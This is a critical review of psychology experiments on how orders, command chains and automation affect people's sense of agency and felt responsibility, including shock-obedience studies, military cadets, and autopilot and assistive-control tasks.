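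The 42 people in the analysis gave average estimates of 348 ms for free choices and 370 ms under orders. The difference was statistically reliable and did not depend on which condition came first or on whether the participant took money. Practice therefore can't explain the whole effect, and neither can an experimenter standing over the participant or a wish for revenge. The order of the conditions did affect behaviour. People who began with free choices took money on 36% of free trials, while those who had first followed orders took it on 14%.

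Controlling for the extra instruction required a different method. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), agents heard a recorded voice before every press. Under orders, it told them whether to give a shock, and in the free-choice condition it said "You can decide". The screen showed which key did what only after this message, so agents could not prepare the finger movement early in either condition.

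In this study, 25 people did the task in a brain scanner, with the experimenter in another room. Their binding was about the same for free choices (73 ms) and under orders (74 ms). Another 25, who had already been victims, did the task outside the scanner, and their binding fell slightly when ordered, from 192 to 176 ms. Felt responsibility fell by more than 60% under orders in both groups.

| Experiment | Main change from the first design | Extra length of estimates under orders |
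|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues 2016, first | None | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues 2016, second | Shocks only, with brain recordings | 58.5 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues 2021, in scanner | Voice before every press, experimenter in another room | −1 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues 2021, outside scanner | Voice before every press | 16 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues 2024 | Experimenter absent, no role swap, varied order of conditions | 21 ms |

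The effect was much smaller in the later designs. Akyüz and colleagues suggest that testing people at home adds noise, but random noise mainly makes a difference harder to detect and doesn't necessarily shrink its average size. Some participants may have doubted that the victim existed, which the researchers did not check. Caspar and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the scanner to the distance between agent and experimenter, noting that Milgram's volunteers also disobeyed more when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. But Akyüz and colleagues found an effect with no experimenter present.

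A simpler explanation is that differences in attention, sequence and surroundings inflated the first results, and that the change due to orders alone is closer to 20 ms than 60 ms. The drop in felt responsibility is much more robust, and was large even in the scanner group, whose binding had not changed.

### Authority, or just fewer options?

Orders restrict a person's choice and also put someone else in charge. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) tested whether restricting choice is enough to reduce the sense of agency by limiting participants' options without having anyone give orders. Participants used a pad of seven buttons. In some blocks they could press only one particular button, in others any of three, and in others any of the seven. Every button produced the same tone 200 ms later, so the choice did not affect the outcome, and nobody was harmed.

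Participants timed the presses and tones on a clock, as in the experiments by Haggard and colleagues. Based on the average errors Barlas and Obhi report for 23 people, the perceived gap between press and tone shrank by about 12 ms with one button, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven. The effect appears to grow steadily with the number of buttons, and people often cite the experiment as evidence that more freedom means more agency.

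In overall binding, only the difference between seven buttons and one was significant, and only because Barlas and Obhi tested for a difference in the direction they had predicted. An ordinary two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold. When a tone followed, people's average errors in timing their own press were almost identical whether they had one, three or seven buttons (between 11 and 13 ms). The errors differed mainly in the baseline blocks, where no tone followed, so some of the apparent gain in agency with seven buttons comes from differences in the baseline.

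The experiments on orders compare having two options with having one. The closest comparison in Barlas and Obhi's data, three buttons against one, gave a non-significant difference of about 18 ms. The effect of orders in the better-controlled studies is similar in size, but the methods are so different that this could be a coincidence.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of authority more directly in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. A senior captain in uniform gave the orders to half of the participants, and a scientist in civilian clothes gave them to the other half. Some participants were first-year officer cadets, for whom a captain is a real superior, and the others were civilian students. Who gave the orders made no significant difference to binding or to the N1 in either group. There were only about 20 people for each combination of participant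 group and order-giver, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of rank, but they should have been able to detect a strong one.

Caspar and colleagues also argue that the number of options isn't the only thing that matters. All their participants had the same two keys, yet orders affected binding in some groups and not in others. An order also doesn't remove an option, since both keys still work and the agent could press the wrong one. The order changes whether she regards pressing that key as something she might do, and this presumably depends on what she thinks of the person giving the order.

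Losing the choice of what to do probably accounts for much of the reduced sense of agency under orders to harm, and nobody has shown that authority contributes separately. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, cite several experiments in which instructions reduced the sense of agency in neutral tasks, though by less than orders to harm did. The difference could be due to authority, or to people being more engaged by choices with real consequences. To separate these explanations, the same people would have to receive the same harmful instructions from a superior and from a source with no authority, such as a random draw.

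### People whose sense of agency survives orders

Some people in the 2021 scanner study had much less binding under orders than when they chose freely, while others had as much or more. Caspar and colleagues used this variation to look for a difference in brain activity between people who keep their sense of agency under orders and people who lose it.

In the medial frontal gyrus, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity on ordered trials relative to free ones was higher in people whose binding held up better under orders. It was also higher in people whose felt responsibility held up better. Activity there was unrelated to how accurately people tracked the length of the delays, which counts against the idea that the area just helps with judging time.

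Earlier studies had linked this part of the brain to choosing between competing actions and to holding back a planned action. Caspar and colleagues therefore suggest that some people still treat the decision as their own when they obey, which brings them into conflict with the order. The idea is attractive, but it rests on a correlation in 25 people and infers a mental process from the location of brain activity. The same activity might mean that these people were more reluctant or thought harder about which key to press, and the researchers did not measure either.

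The study also bears on whether binding and ratings reflect the same experience. People whose binding fell more under orders tended to report a larger drop in responsibility, though the correlation was a modest 0.38, significant on a one-sided test. Dewey and Knoblich had found no link between binding and reported agency. The results may differ because people in the scanner rated their responsibility, while Dewey and Knoblich's participants judged whether they had caused a tone.

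Each of these scores is a difference between two conditions, so a large score could mean that orders weakened a person's sense of agency or that free choice strengthened it. Caspar and colleagues say they can't tell which. The personality and empathy questionnaires from 2016 were also poor predictors of who would be affected, since their correlations with the effect of orders were generally weak.

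### Cadets, officers and privates

Soldiers routinely take orders, so they might respond differently from students. The 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues compared 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all men. Participants again gave shocks either freely or on orders.

People differ in how they use a scale of milliseconds, so the researchers converted each estimate into a z-score by subtracting the person's average estimate and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's estimates. A negative score means the estimate was shorter than that person's average, which the researchers interpreted as a stronger sense of agency.

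The civilians scored −0.17 when choosing freely and 0.11 under orders, which is the usual effect of orders. The cadets' scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Caspar and colleagues supported this with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. It was 55 for the civilians and 0.26 for the cadets, so the cadets' data were about four times more likely if orders made no difference.

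This could mean that cadets keep a strong sense of agency under orders, or that their sense of agency is always weak. Caspar and colleagues concluded that it is always weak, because the cadets' free-choice score (−0.03) was higher than the civilians'.

The z-scores are a poor basis for that conclusion. They show only how each condition compares with a person's own average, so differences between people's averages are lost. Suppose one cadet estimates 300 ms in both conditions and another estimates 450 ms in both. The first has much more binding, but both will score about zero. Any group whose estimates do not change under orders will tend to score near zero when choosing freely, and so will seem to have less agency than a group whose estimates do change. The data do show that orders made less difference to the cadets.

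A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had trained as officers for about five years and had reached the rank of lieutenant. The privates had served for a similar time, but their training emphasized accountability less.

| Group | Estimates longer under orders? | N1, free choice (microvolts) | N1, under orders (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets | No clear difference | −10.3 | −7.7 |
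| Senior cadets | Yes | −10.9 | −10.7 |
| Privates | No clear difference | −7.8 | −6.9 |

The senior cadets' estimates resembled those of civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that military life weakens the sense of agency and that officer training restores it, at least when officers are free to choose.

Orders weakened the junior cadets' N1 response to the tone without changing their time estimates, whereas for the senior cadets orders changed the time estimates but not the N1. In 2016 the two measures had changed together, which made each look like support for the other. Since one can change without the other, a weaker N1 under orders should not count as a second measure of the feeling of agency. As a measure of how strongly people process an outcome, the N1 favours the senior cadets, whose response stayed strong under orders. The privates' response was weak whether or not they had chosen.

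### Why these comparisons can't show what training does

Both military studies were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers tested different people once each and did not follow anyone through training. Senior cadets and privates differ in more than their training. The officers had master's degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate, and Caspar and colleagues note that people with more education tend to have a stronger N1. The army also selects people for each path, and people choose which path to pursue.

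The researchers tried to test for selection by comparing junior cadets who later left the academy with those who stayed. If training had no effect and the army simply kept people with a strong sense of agency, those who stayed should already have resembled the senior cadets. Instead, they had weaker binding and a weaker N1 than those who left. This counts against that explanation, but it also suggests that the people who stay are not a random sample of those who join, which makes any comparison between ranks harder to interpret. The test covered only cadets, so it does not show who becomes a private.

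The researchers tested the first study's first-year cadets at the very start of their training, to limit how well the cadets knew each other. If these cadets already differed from civilians, a few weeks of army life seems a less likely cause than their age (they were three years younger on average) or something about who applies. Caspar and colleagues looked for personality traits that might explain the difference and found none, but they can't have measured everything that distinguishes people who want to be officers.

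The researchers call their suggestions about training tentative. A news item from CRCN, the Brussels research centre where several of them worked, is titled *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*, a claim that goes well beyond the data. To test that claim, researchers would have to test the same recruits before and after training, and preferably assign some of them at random to a course that stresses accountability.

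Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) used brain imaging to compare civilians and officer cadets as they gave mild shocks freely or on orders. Temporal binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, was weaker under orders. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no difference in brain activity between the two groups. They took this to suggest that people's everyday environments have little influence on how the brain handles such decisions.

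The study was too small to support that. According to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, it had 19 cadets and 24 civilians, and groups of this size would reveal only large differences. The cadets were also training to be officers. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, said that people who merely carry out orders might respond differently, since the earlier work had found a weaker sense of agency at low rank. The main evidence about such soldiers still comes from only 27 privates in the 2020 study.

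### Refusing the order

In most of these experiments, almost everyone obeyed. Participants in the 2021 scanner study disobeyed on average in only 1.4 of 48 trials, so researchers who wanted to study refusal had to encourage it. *When the brain says "No!"* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024) and *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) used a design in which the experimenter ordered a shock on two thirds of trials. Participants heard beforehand that they did not have to follow the instructions and that the decision was ultimately theirs, which made the orders close to advice.

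The 2024 study tested civilians, whose binding z-scores were no different when they refused orders than when they obeyed, and the Bayes factors favoured no effect. In 2025 Tricoche and colleagues compared the same civilians with 53 officer cadets. The cadets refused less often. Five civilians had repeatedly given shocks against orders, but no cadets did.

Binding was weaker when people refused, particularly among the cadets, although one might expect the opposite if refusal is an assertion of agency. The BIAL Foundation's *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, a project summary by the researchers, presents reduced agency during refusal as a finding about soldiers. The paper gives weaker support for this, because its Bayes factors were either inconclusive or favoured no effect. By contrast, the cadets who refused most often tended to have stronger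 binding, though the evidence for this was strong under only one of the two scoring methods.

Le and Caspar later found a difference between refusing and obeying, which the 2025 study had not. They tested 70 people in Ghent, mostly students, from many countries. The experimenter ordered a shock on 64 of 96 trials, and participants earned nothing extra for obeying or refusing. On average, participants underestimated the delay by 108 ms when they refused to give a shock and by 77 ms when they obeyed and gave one. Le and Caspar suggest that defying an immoral order may restore the experience of authorship.

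Another comparison in their data makes this doubtful. When people obeyed an order *not* to give a shock, they underestimated the delay by 100 ms, which was not significantly different from the underestimate when they refused to give one. Binding was stronger when the victim was unharmed, whether people had obeyed or refused. The difference therefore seems to depend on the shock, although the shock had not changed the effect of orders in 2016.

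A difference in procedure may explain why. In the earlier experiments the shock arrived with the tone, but Le and Caspar describe the shock as following the key press immediately, with the tone coming later. On shock trials, participants watching the victim's hand on a screen would therefore have seen it twitch during the interval they were judging. That could have lengthened their estimates without affecting their sense of agency.

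Le and Caspar mainly wanted to test engaged followership, a rival to Milgram's account of obedience. According to this theory, people obey harmful orders because they identify with the person in charge and that person's cause, so they would have no reason to feel like mere instruments. The researchers used a questionnaire from the end of the session to divide participants into those who identified more and less with the experimenter.

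The two groups refused equally often. The Bayes factor was 0.19, so the data were about five times more likely if identification made no difference. The groups also reported similar levels of responsibility. These results count against a strong version of engaged followership, at least for mild shocks in a university laboratory. The z-scores for binding did suggest a difference between the groups, but the raw estimates did not. In the z-scores, people who identified less with the experimenter had stronger binding when they refused than when they obeyed and gave a shock, while the others did not.

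Felt responsibility was more closely related to what people did. Participants rated it at 71 out of 100 on average, about twice the average under orders in 2016, although this experiment had no free-choice condition for comparison. Those who felt more responsible refused more often in a statistical model that accounted for several other traits, but the simple correlation was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Feeling responsible may have led some people to refuse, but participants gave the ratings after the last trial, when those who had refused could take credit for refusing and those who had given dozens of shocks had a reason to play down their part.

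## Experiments in which people give orders to others or to a computer

If people who obey orders lose some of their sense of agency, the person in charge might gain it. The military tradition of holding officers answerable for what their soldiers do rests on a similar assumption. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, called this the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, because someone would still feel that they had caused the harm. Under their "socially pessimistic" alternative, nobody would feel this, because the person obeying did not choose the act and the commander did not perform it.

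### Commanding by voice and by keyboard

The researchers tested women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent's task was the same as in the 2016 coercion experiment, with real shocks, but the orders came from another volunteer. In the coercive condition, the commander stood beside the agent and decided on each trial whether the agent should give a shock, and both earned five cents for every shock. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided while the commander sat and watched. The commander and the agent each privately estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone.

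| Role (35 participants) | Chooses | Presses the key | Estimated delay | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, free choice | Yes | Yes | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, under orders | No | Yes | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | Yes | No | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, watching | No | No | 475 ms | Not reported |

Agents' estimates were 50 ms longer under orders, even though the orders came from another student who would soon swap places with them. The effect evidently doesn't require an established authority.

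Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference. Commanders also gave longer estimates than free agents, which later papers cite as evidence that giving orders weakens the sense of agency. Yet the commanders said they felt very responsible, and their ratings were not significantly lower than those of free agents. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly.

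A simpler explanation for the timing result is that the commanders were judging the delay after someone else's key press, and much of binding seems to come from moving one's own body. To address this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment, with 31 usable participants, in which commanders gave their orders by pressing a key. The order then appeared on the agent's screen, and the agent pressed the matching key on her keyboard.

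This experiment also controlled for the extra instruction that agents under orders had received in 2016. An instruction appeared on every trial, but in the free-choice condition agents could ignore it. Their estimates averaged 372 ms in that condition and 413 ms when they had to obey, so the extra instruction can't explain the effect of orders.

Commanders now estimated the delay between their own key press and the tone. They wore headphones so that they could not hear the agent's key. Their errors did not differ significantly between conditions. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people do not have a full sense of agency when they choose an outcome but leave someone else to bring it about.

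The data don't establish that. The commander's interval included the time the agent took to read the order and respond, which made it longer and more variable than the intervals in most binding experiments. In one condition, the instruction on the agent's screen matched the commander's choice only by chance. Commanders had much less control in that condition, but their binding did not fall, so the measure may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. Commanders also never gave a shock themselves over a similar interval, so their binding could have been equally weak or equally strong in every condition.

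### Where the responsibility went

The ratings from the second experiment tell a different story.

| Condition | Agent's felt responsibility | Commander's felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may ignore the instruction | 83% | 42% |
| Agent must obey the commander's choice | 37% | 90% |
| Agent must obey an instruction that matches the commander's choice only by chance | 36% | 64% |

When agents had to obey, their average rating was 46 points lower and the commanders' was 48 points higher. The close match may be partly a coincidence, because the ratings are not shares of a fixed total. Each woman also rated both roles after the session and may have tried to make her answers consistent. Still, the ratings fit the optimistic hypothesis well. People who give orders that others must follow judge themselves responsible for the result, even if their timing estimates do not reflect this.

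In the chance condition, commanders' ratings were 26 points lower than when their choice determined the order, but agents did not feel any more responsible. This shows that felt responsibility can drop for one person in a chain without rising for another. The participants knew that the link between the commanders' choice and the order was random, so the result doesn't show what happens with a machine that people trust.

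Participants did not consistently order more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents. They ordered slightly more in the first experiment (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60) but fewer in the second (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues speculate that agents gave more shocks in the second experiment because the victim could not see the instructions and so could not tell who had decided on each shock.

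### Passing on an order, or giving one to a robot

A real chain of command often includes people who neither make the decision nor carry it out. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants pressed a key to tell an agent whether to shock a victim, whose hand they watched on video. As commanders, they chose which order to send, in one condition to a person and in another to a robot, a mechanical device that pressed the button. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a person.

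In a study of 48 people who did the task while wearing scalp electrodes, participants felt 86% responsible on average when they commanded the robot, 76% when they commanded a person and 56% when they relayed an order. In a separate brain-scanning study, the figures were 82%, 81% and 56%. Intermediaries felt less responsible than commanders in both studies, but only the electrode study found a clear difference between commanding a robot and commanding a person. The researchers explain that difference by saying that people can share responsibility with another human, but not with a device that has no intentions. The robot only carried out decisions, so this finding doesn't apply directly to software that proposes targets.

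Twenty-eight people gave timing estimates, which did not differ between the three conditions. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that participants never gave the shock directly, so the result can't show whether their sense of agency was low or high in all three.

The electrodes did pick up a difference in the P3, a brain response that in this experiment was larger when participants saw a shock than when they saw none. The increase was 8.5 microvolts when they commanded the robot and 5.1 when they commanded a person. The larger increase with the robot might only mean that it held their attention better. But in a follow-up where a robot always carried out the order, the P3 response to pain was about twice as large for commanders as for intermediaries. The robot's novelty can't explain that difference, since both roles involved a robot. People may take in the victim's pain more fully when they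 make the decision themselves and no other person carries it out.

In each study, more than a quarter of participants admitted that, as intermediaries, they had sometimes changed the order they were supposed to relay, and ten did so to spare the victim.

### How far the feeling reaches

Commanders might feel agency over what the next person does but not over what happens after that. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Action and perception in social contexts* by pairing a "leader" with a "follower". The leader pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded up to 600 ms later. The follower pressed another key as quickly as possible after hearing the tone. In a second experiment, the follower's press produced another tone. Both people estimated the time between these events.

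Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's press and the first tone, and for the gap between that tone and the follower's press. Pfister and colleagues interpreted the second result as reflecting a sense of agency over another person's action. Leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of the gap between the follower's press and the final tone, and the researchers found no sign of binding in either.

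These comparisons are relative, so a difference between leader and follower could come from either person's estimate. The follower was rushing to press a key while the leader waited, which could have lengthened the follower's estimate without changing the leader's. Most of the differences were only just significant, on one-sided tests. Leaders chose only when to act, while a military commander also chooses what should happen.

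In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the person following orders with a computer. In their second study, people played a simple online game in which a ghost moved left or right, winning or losing points. In the specific condition, players pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The researchers recruited 50 people and analysed data from 47.

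| Gap | Average timing score | Interpretation by Didion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to computer's voice | −41.9 ms | Binding |
| Computer's voice to ghost's movement | +30.6 ms (p = .059) | No binding |

Choosing the direction made no significant difference to these scores, but it greatly affected whether players said they had caused the movement. They mostly said they had when they picked the direction and mostly said they had not when the computer picked it, even when the computer's choice won them points.

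The judgements are easier to interpret than the timing. The second gap began with the computer's voice, so it did not measure how close the movement seemed to the player's own key press. The timing scores are what remained after Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of the gap's length, so they average about zero over all the trials. If the score for one gap is negative, the other must be positive. Suppose players underestimated the first gap by 100 ms and the second by 30 ms. Other things being equal, the scores would be −35 and +35, and the second gap would appear to show no binding even though players had underestimated it. The study therefore shows that binding was stronger for the first gap, but it cannot rule out binding for the second.

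Players took part unsupervised, with only game points at stake, and the researchers warn that the results may not extend to command and control systems. They still suggest that designers who want users to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should not rely on users' immediate feelings. A system could instead slow users down and make them think about their part in the outcome.

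### Sharing control with a computer

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), 46 students used motorised arms to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone. They did this alone or shared control of the cursor with another student or a computer. The computer picked a button at random, pulled the student's hand towards it and never gave way.

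On a scale from −3 to +3, students' average sense of agency was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a human partner and −2.24 with the computer, which had taken over almost all of the control. Yet their estimates of the delay before the tone, used to measure binding, averaged about 495, 518 and 488 ms and did not differ significantly. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding depends on how predictable the action is, since the computer moved smoothly and students could easily tell when the button would go down.

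Binding was somewhat related to agency in the human pairs. Students who reported more agency showed stronger binding relative to their solo trials, as did those who tended to lead the movement. There were no such differences to study with the computer, because it always led.

People can show binding even for a machine they neither command nor help. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, had people watch a humanoid robot press a key that produced a tone. The perceived time of the robot's press shifted towards the tone by an amount not significantly different from that for people's own presses. The shift was larger in people who were more inclined to attribute intentions to robots. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, point out that binding in a joint task could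 reflect agency over one's own action, the partner's action, or what the pair does together. Ratings are therefore a better guide than binding to who in a chain feels like the author.

### A commander, an approving officer and a weapon operator

Suppose a colonel orders a unit to destroy rocket launchers in a district. Software flags a lorry as a launcher, a captain approves the strike, and a sergeant fires. None of these experiments included such a chain, so the following predictions are inferred from studies of volunteers who gave mild shocks or played a game.

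The colonel resembles the commanders whose orders others had to follow, who rated their responsibility at between 76% and 90%. But the colonel did not choose this lorry, and players who pressed the space bar and let the computer fill in the details mostly denied causing the result. The colonel may therefore feel responsible for the campaign but much less so for this strike. Giving the captain a real power to refuse, as a safeguard against bad orders, could weaken the colonel's feeling of responsibility further, since commanders in 2018 reported only 42% when agents could ignore them.

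The prediction for the captain depends on what approval involves. If the captain examines the evidence and could readily reject the lorry or pick another target, the captain is most like the commanders, or the players who used the arrow keys. If approval is a formality, the captain has the same formal powers but is more like an intermediary, whose felt responsibility averaged about 56%.

The sergeant resembles the agents under orders, who rated their responsibility at about 35% to 40%, the lowest of the three figures, even though the sergeant fires. Seeing the lorry and the people in it could make the sergeant feel more responsible than that, and none of these experiments involved anything as serious as a death.

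All three might feel less responsible than someone who found the lorry, chose to attack it and fired. The colonel could point to the captain's approval, the captain to the software and the sergeant to the order. To test this, researchers would have to ask each of them separately about the same strike, before any of them knew whom it had killed. Their answers might also differ from the students' because the volunteers who gave shocks in 2018 knew that they would play every role, including the victim. Caspar and colleagues suspect that this made it easier to spread the responsibility.

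## Experiments in which a machine takes over part of the task

How responsible a captain feels may depend on how much of the work software has already done. Researchers automate a task one step at a time and test whether people's sense of agency falls with each step.

### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of whom had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each participant watched a simulated aircraft follow a set route. When another aircraft appeared on the route, either the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message and a second sound showed whether the manoeuvre had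 worked.

| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The machine detected the other aircraft at every level, so even the most manual condition included some automation. Participants did nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each trial they estimated the delay before the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

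With each step the machine took over, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpreted both changes as a gradual loss of agency. At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and judged the same delay, and only their earlier actions differed. Choosing and setting the heading therefore seem to affect how people experience the result of the final press. The third level looks most like a hurried approval, since the machine has worked out and entered the whole manoeuvre and the person only engages it.

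Several features of the experiment make the timing result less certain than its reputation suggests. Automation significantly affected the estimates at the two longer delays but not at 750 ms. This is odd, because Haggard and colleagues found the strongest binding at their shortest delay and little beyond half a second. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own range of delays in which binding occurs, much as rats best learn to avoid a food when illness follows it after a natural digestive delay.

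Attention could also explain the pattern. Time tends to seem longer to people who have little else to do, and participants had less to do at higher levels of automation. If this made their estimates 10% longer, it would add 75 ms at the shortest delay and 225 ms at the longest. The smaller change would be easy to miss with three trials per person at each delay and level. The estimates would then reflect idleness, not a weaker link between an action and its effect.

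Berberian and colleagues also report a strong average correlation (−0.84) between people's estimates and their ratings, which they take as support for using binding to measure agency. But they calculated each person's correlation from only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. When one measure rises at every level and the other falls, four points will usually give a strong negative correlation, whatever the two measures reflect. The correlation is therefore mostly a result of both measures changing with automation, and it doesn't show that people with stronger binding felt more in control.

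In full automation there was no button press, so participants judged the delay from the green light and sound instead. They were comparing two signals from the machine, and the missing movement alone could have lengthened their estimates. This affects only the last step of the rise in estimates, because participants pressed the button at the other three levels.

The ratings are more straightforward, though partly because they were accurate. People who did less said they had caused less. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) caution in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that when people notice that an experiment has several conditions, they tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt much the same in all of them. Participants who went through all four levels of autopilot almost certainly noticed the differences.

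### Help that preserves or raises the sense of agency

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues expected a similar steady decline but didn't find one. They had 24 people move a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they liked, while the computer pulled the pointer towards the nearer target as if by gravity. Participants heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms after hitting the target and estimated the delay.

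| Help from the computer | Average estimate minus true delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Mild help left binding unchanged, although people's remarks suggest they had noticed the help. Binding weakened between mild and medium help, then stayed about the same at the highest level, where the pointer moved to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a "sweet spot", where a computer improves performance without reducing the sense of agency. The evidence for this is weak, since the overall difference between the four levels was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

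Another experiment in the same paper shows that other features of a machine, such as the input device, can also affect binding. The perceived gap shrank by 109 ms when people triggered a beep by tapping their own arm, compared with 43 ms when they pressed a key. Changing the input device had more than twice the effect of any level of help, although this experiment used the clock method, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Anyone using binding to compare two systems would have to keep the controls identical.

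People's ratings of their sense of agency can rise when a computer helps them. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a box with the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. On half the trials, the computer carried out every command. On the other half, when the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the box, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. The students had been told that the dot would sometimes be out of their control, but not that the computer would help.

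At the 100 ms delay, the help didn't change how much control students reported. At 400 and 700 ms, they reported more control with help than without, even though the computer ignored 44% and 50% of their commands, respectively. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was already on course. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people being unaware of the help, because another team later found it in people who knew, according to the 2019 review by Wen and colleagues.

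Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their errors by a set percentage before showing them the cursor:

visible error = actual error × (1 − level of automation)

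If a participant was 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appeared 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. At 100% it stayed in the centre whatever the participant did. In two other conditions the computer made the errors larger. Participants did not know that the computer was changing the size of their errors. After each trial they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had done.

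| Level of automation | Felt control, compared with manual | Felt performance, compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| −66% (errors enlarged) | Lower | Lower |
| −33% (errors enlarged) | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

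Ueda and colleagues found that 33% was the only level of automation at which people felt significantly more in control than they did with no help. At 90%, when the computer was removing nine tenths of their error, they felt about as much in control as they did unaided. These data support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that automation boosts the sense of agency until it exceeds 90%.

The 90% figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of automation, because it describes how much a computer corrects a continuous movement, not how many steps of a task it performs. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary. For example, they expect it to be higher on a tanker, which responds so slowly that the person steering can't easily tell what the automation has changed.

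### Why performance and control pull in opposite directions

In these games, people could judge their control by whether the object responded to their commands or by whether it ended up where they wanted it. A computer that filters commands makes the object follow people's commands less closely but brings it closer to where they want it, so its effect on the sense of agency depends on which cue they rely on.

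Wen and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these influences in the dot game. Help raised the ratings only by improving performance. Delay lowered them mainly directly, and to a lesser extent by making performance worse. Good performance couldn't fully make up for a slow response. Students who had help at the 400 ms delay did about as well as unaided students at 100 ms, or better, but felt less in control.

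This fits the view of Synofzik and colleagues that the brain gives the most weight to reliable cues. When the dot responded at once, students could check each turn against the key they had pressed. When it lagged, they could no longer tell which press had caused which turn, so they relied more on the result. In the joystick task, by contrast, heavy automation kept the cursor centred even when people's hands drifted. They could easily tell that the cursor was not following their hand, and they stopped taking credit for its accuracy.

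People's sense of agency depends on how the help feels as well as how much there is. The 2019 review by Wen and colleagues describes a driving simulator that intervened only when the car was leaving its lane. Drivers still reported less agency than in manual driving, probably because they could easily tell when the system was steering. The review also describes operators of a remote-controlled construction machine, who kept a strong sense of agency when the computer blended an ideal path with their own movements but felt much less when it steered directly for the goal.

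Other experiments have raised people's ratings of agency without giving them more control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had players steer a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Players succeeded only if the target was white when the dot arrived, so success depended partly on luck, but they reported more control after succeeding. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle. On 86% of trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did, and participants knew that such trials existed. They still reported more agency on automatic trials when the circle flashed at their key press.

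A machine could also make it easier or harder to choose an action. Across three experiments, *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) found that people reported less agency when the researchers made it harder to select an action, for example by making the signal ambiguous. A recommendation that settles a hard question might therefore raise an operator's sense of agency, and one that contradicts the operator's own reading of the evidence might lower it. Both effects are guesses, because nobody in these experiments received advice.

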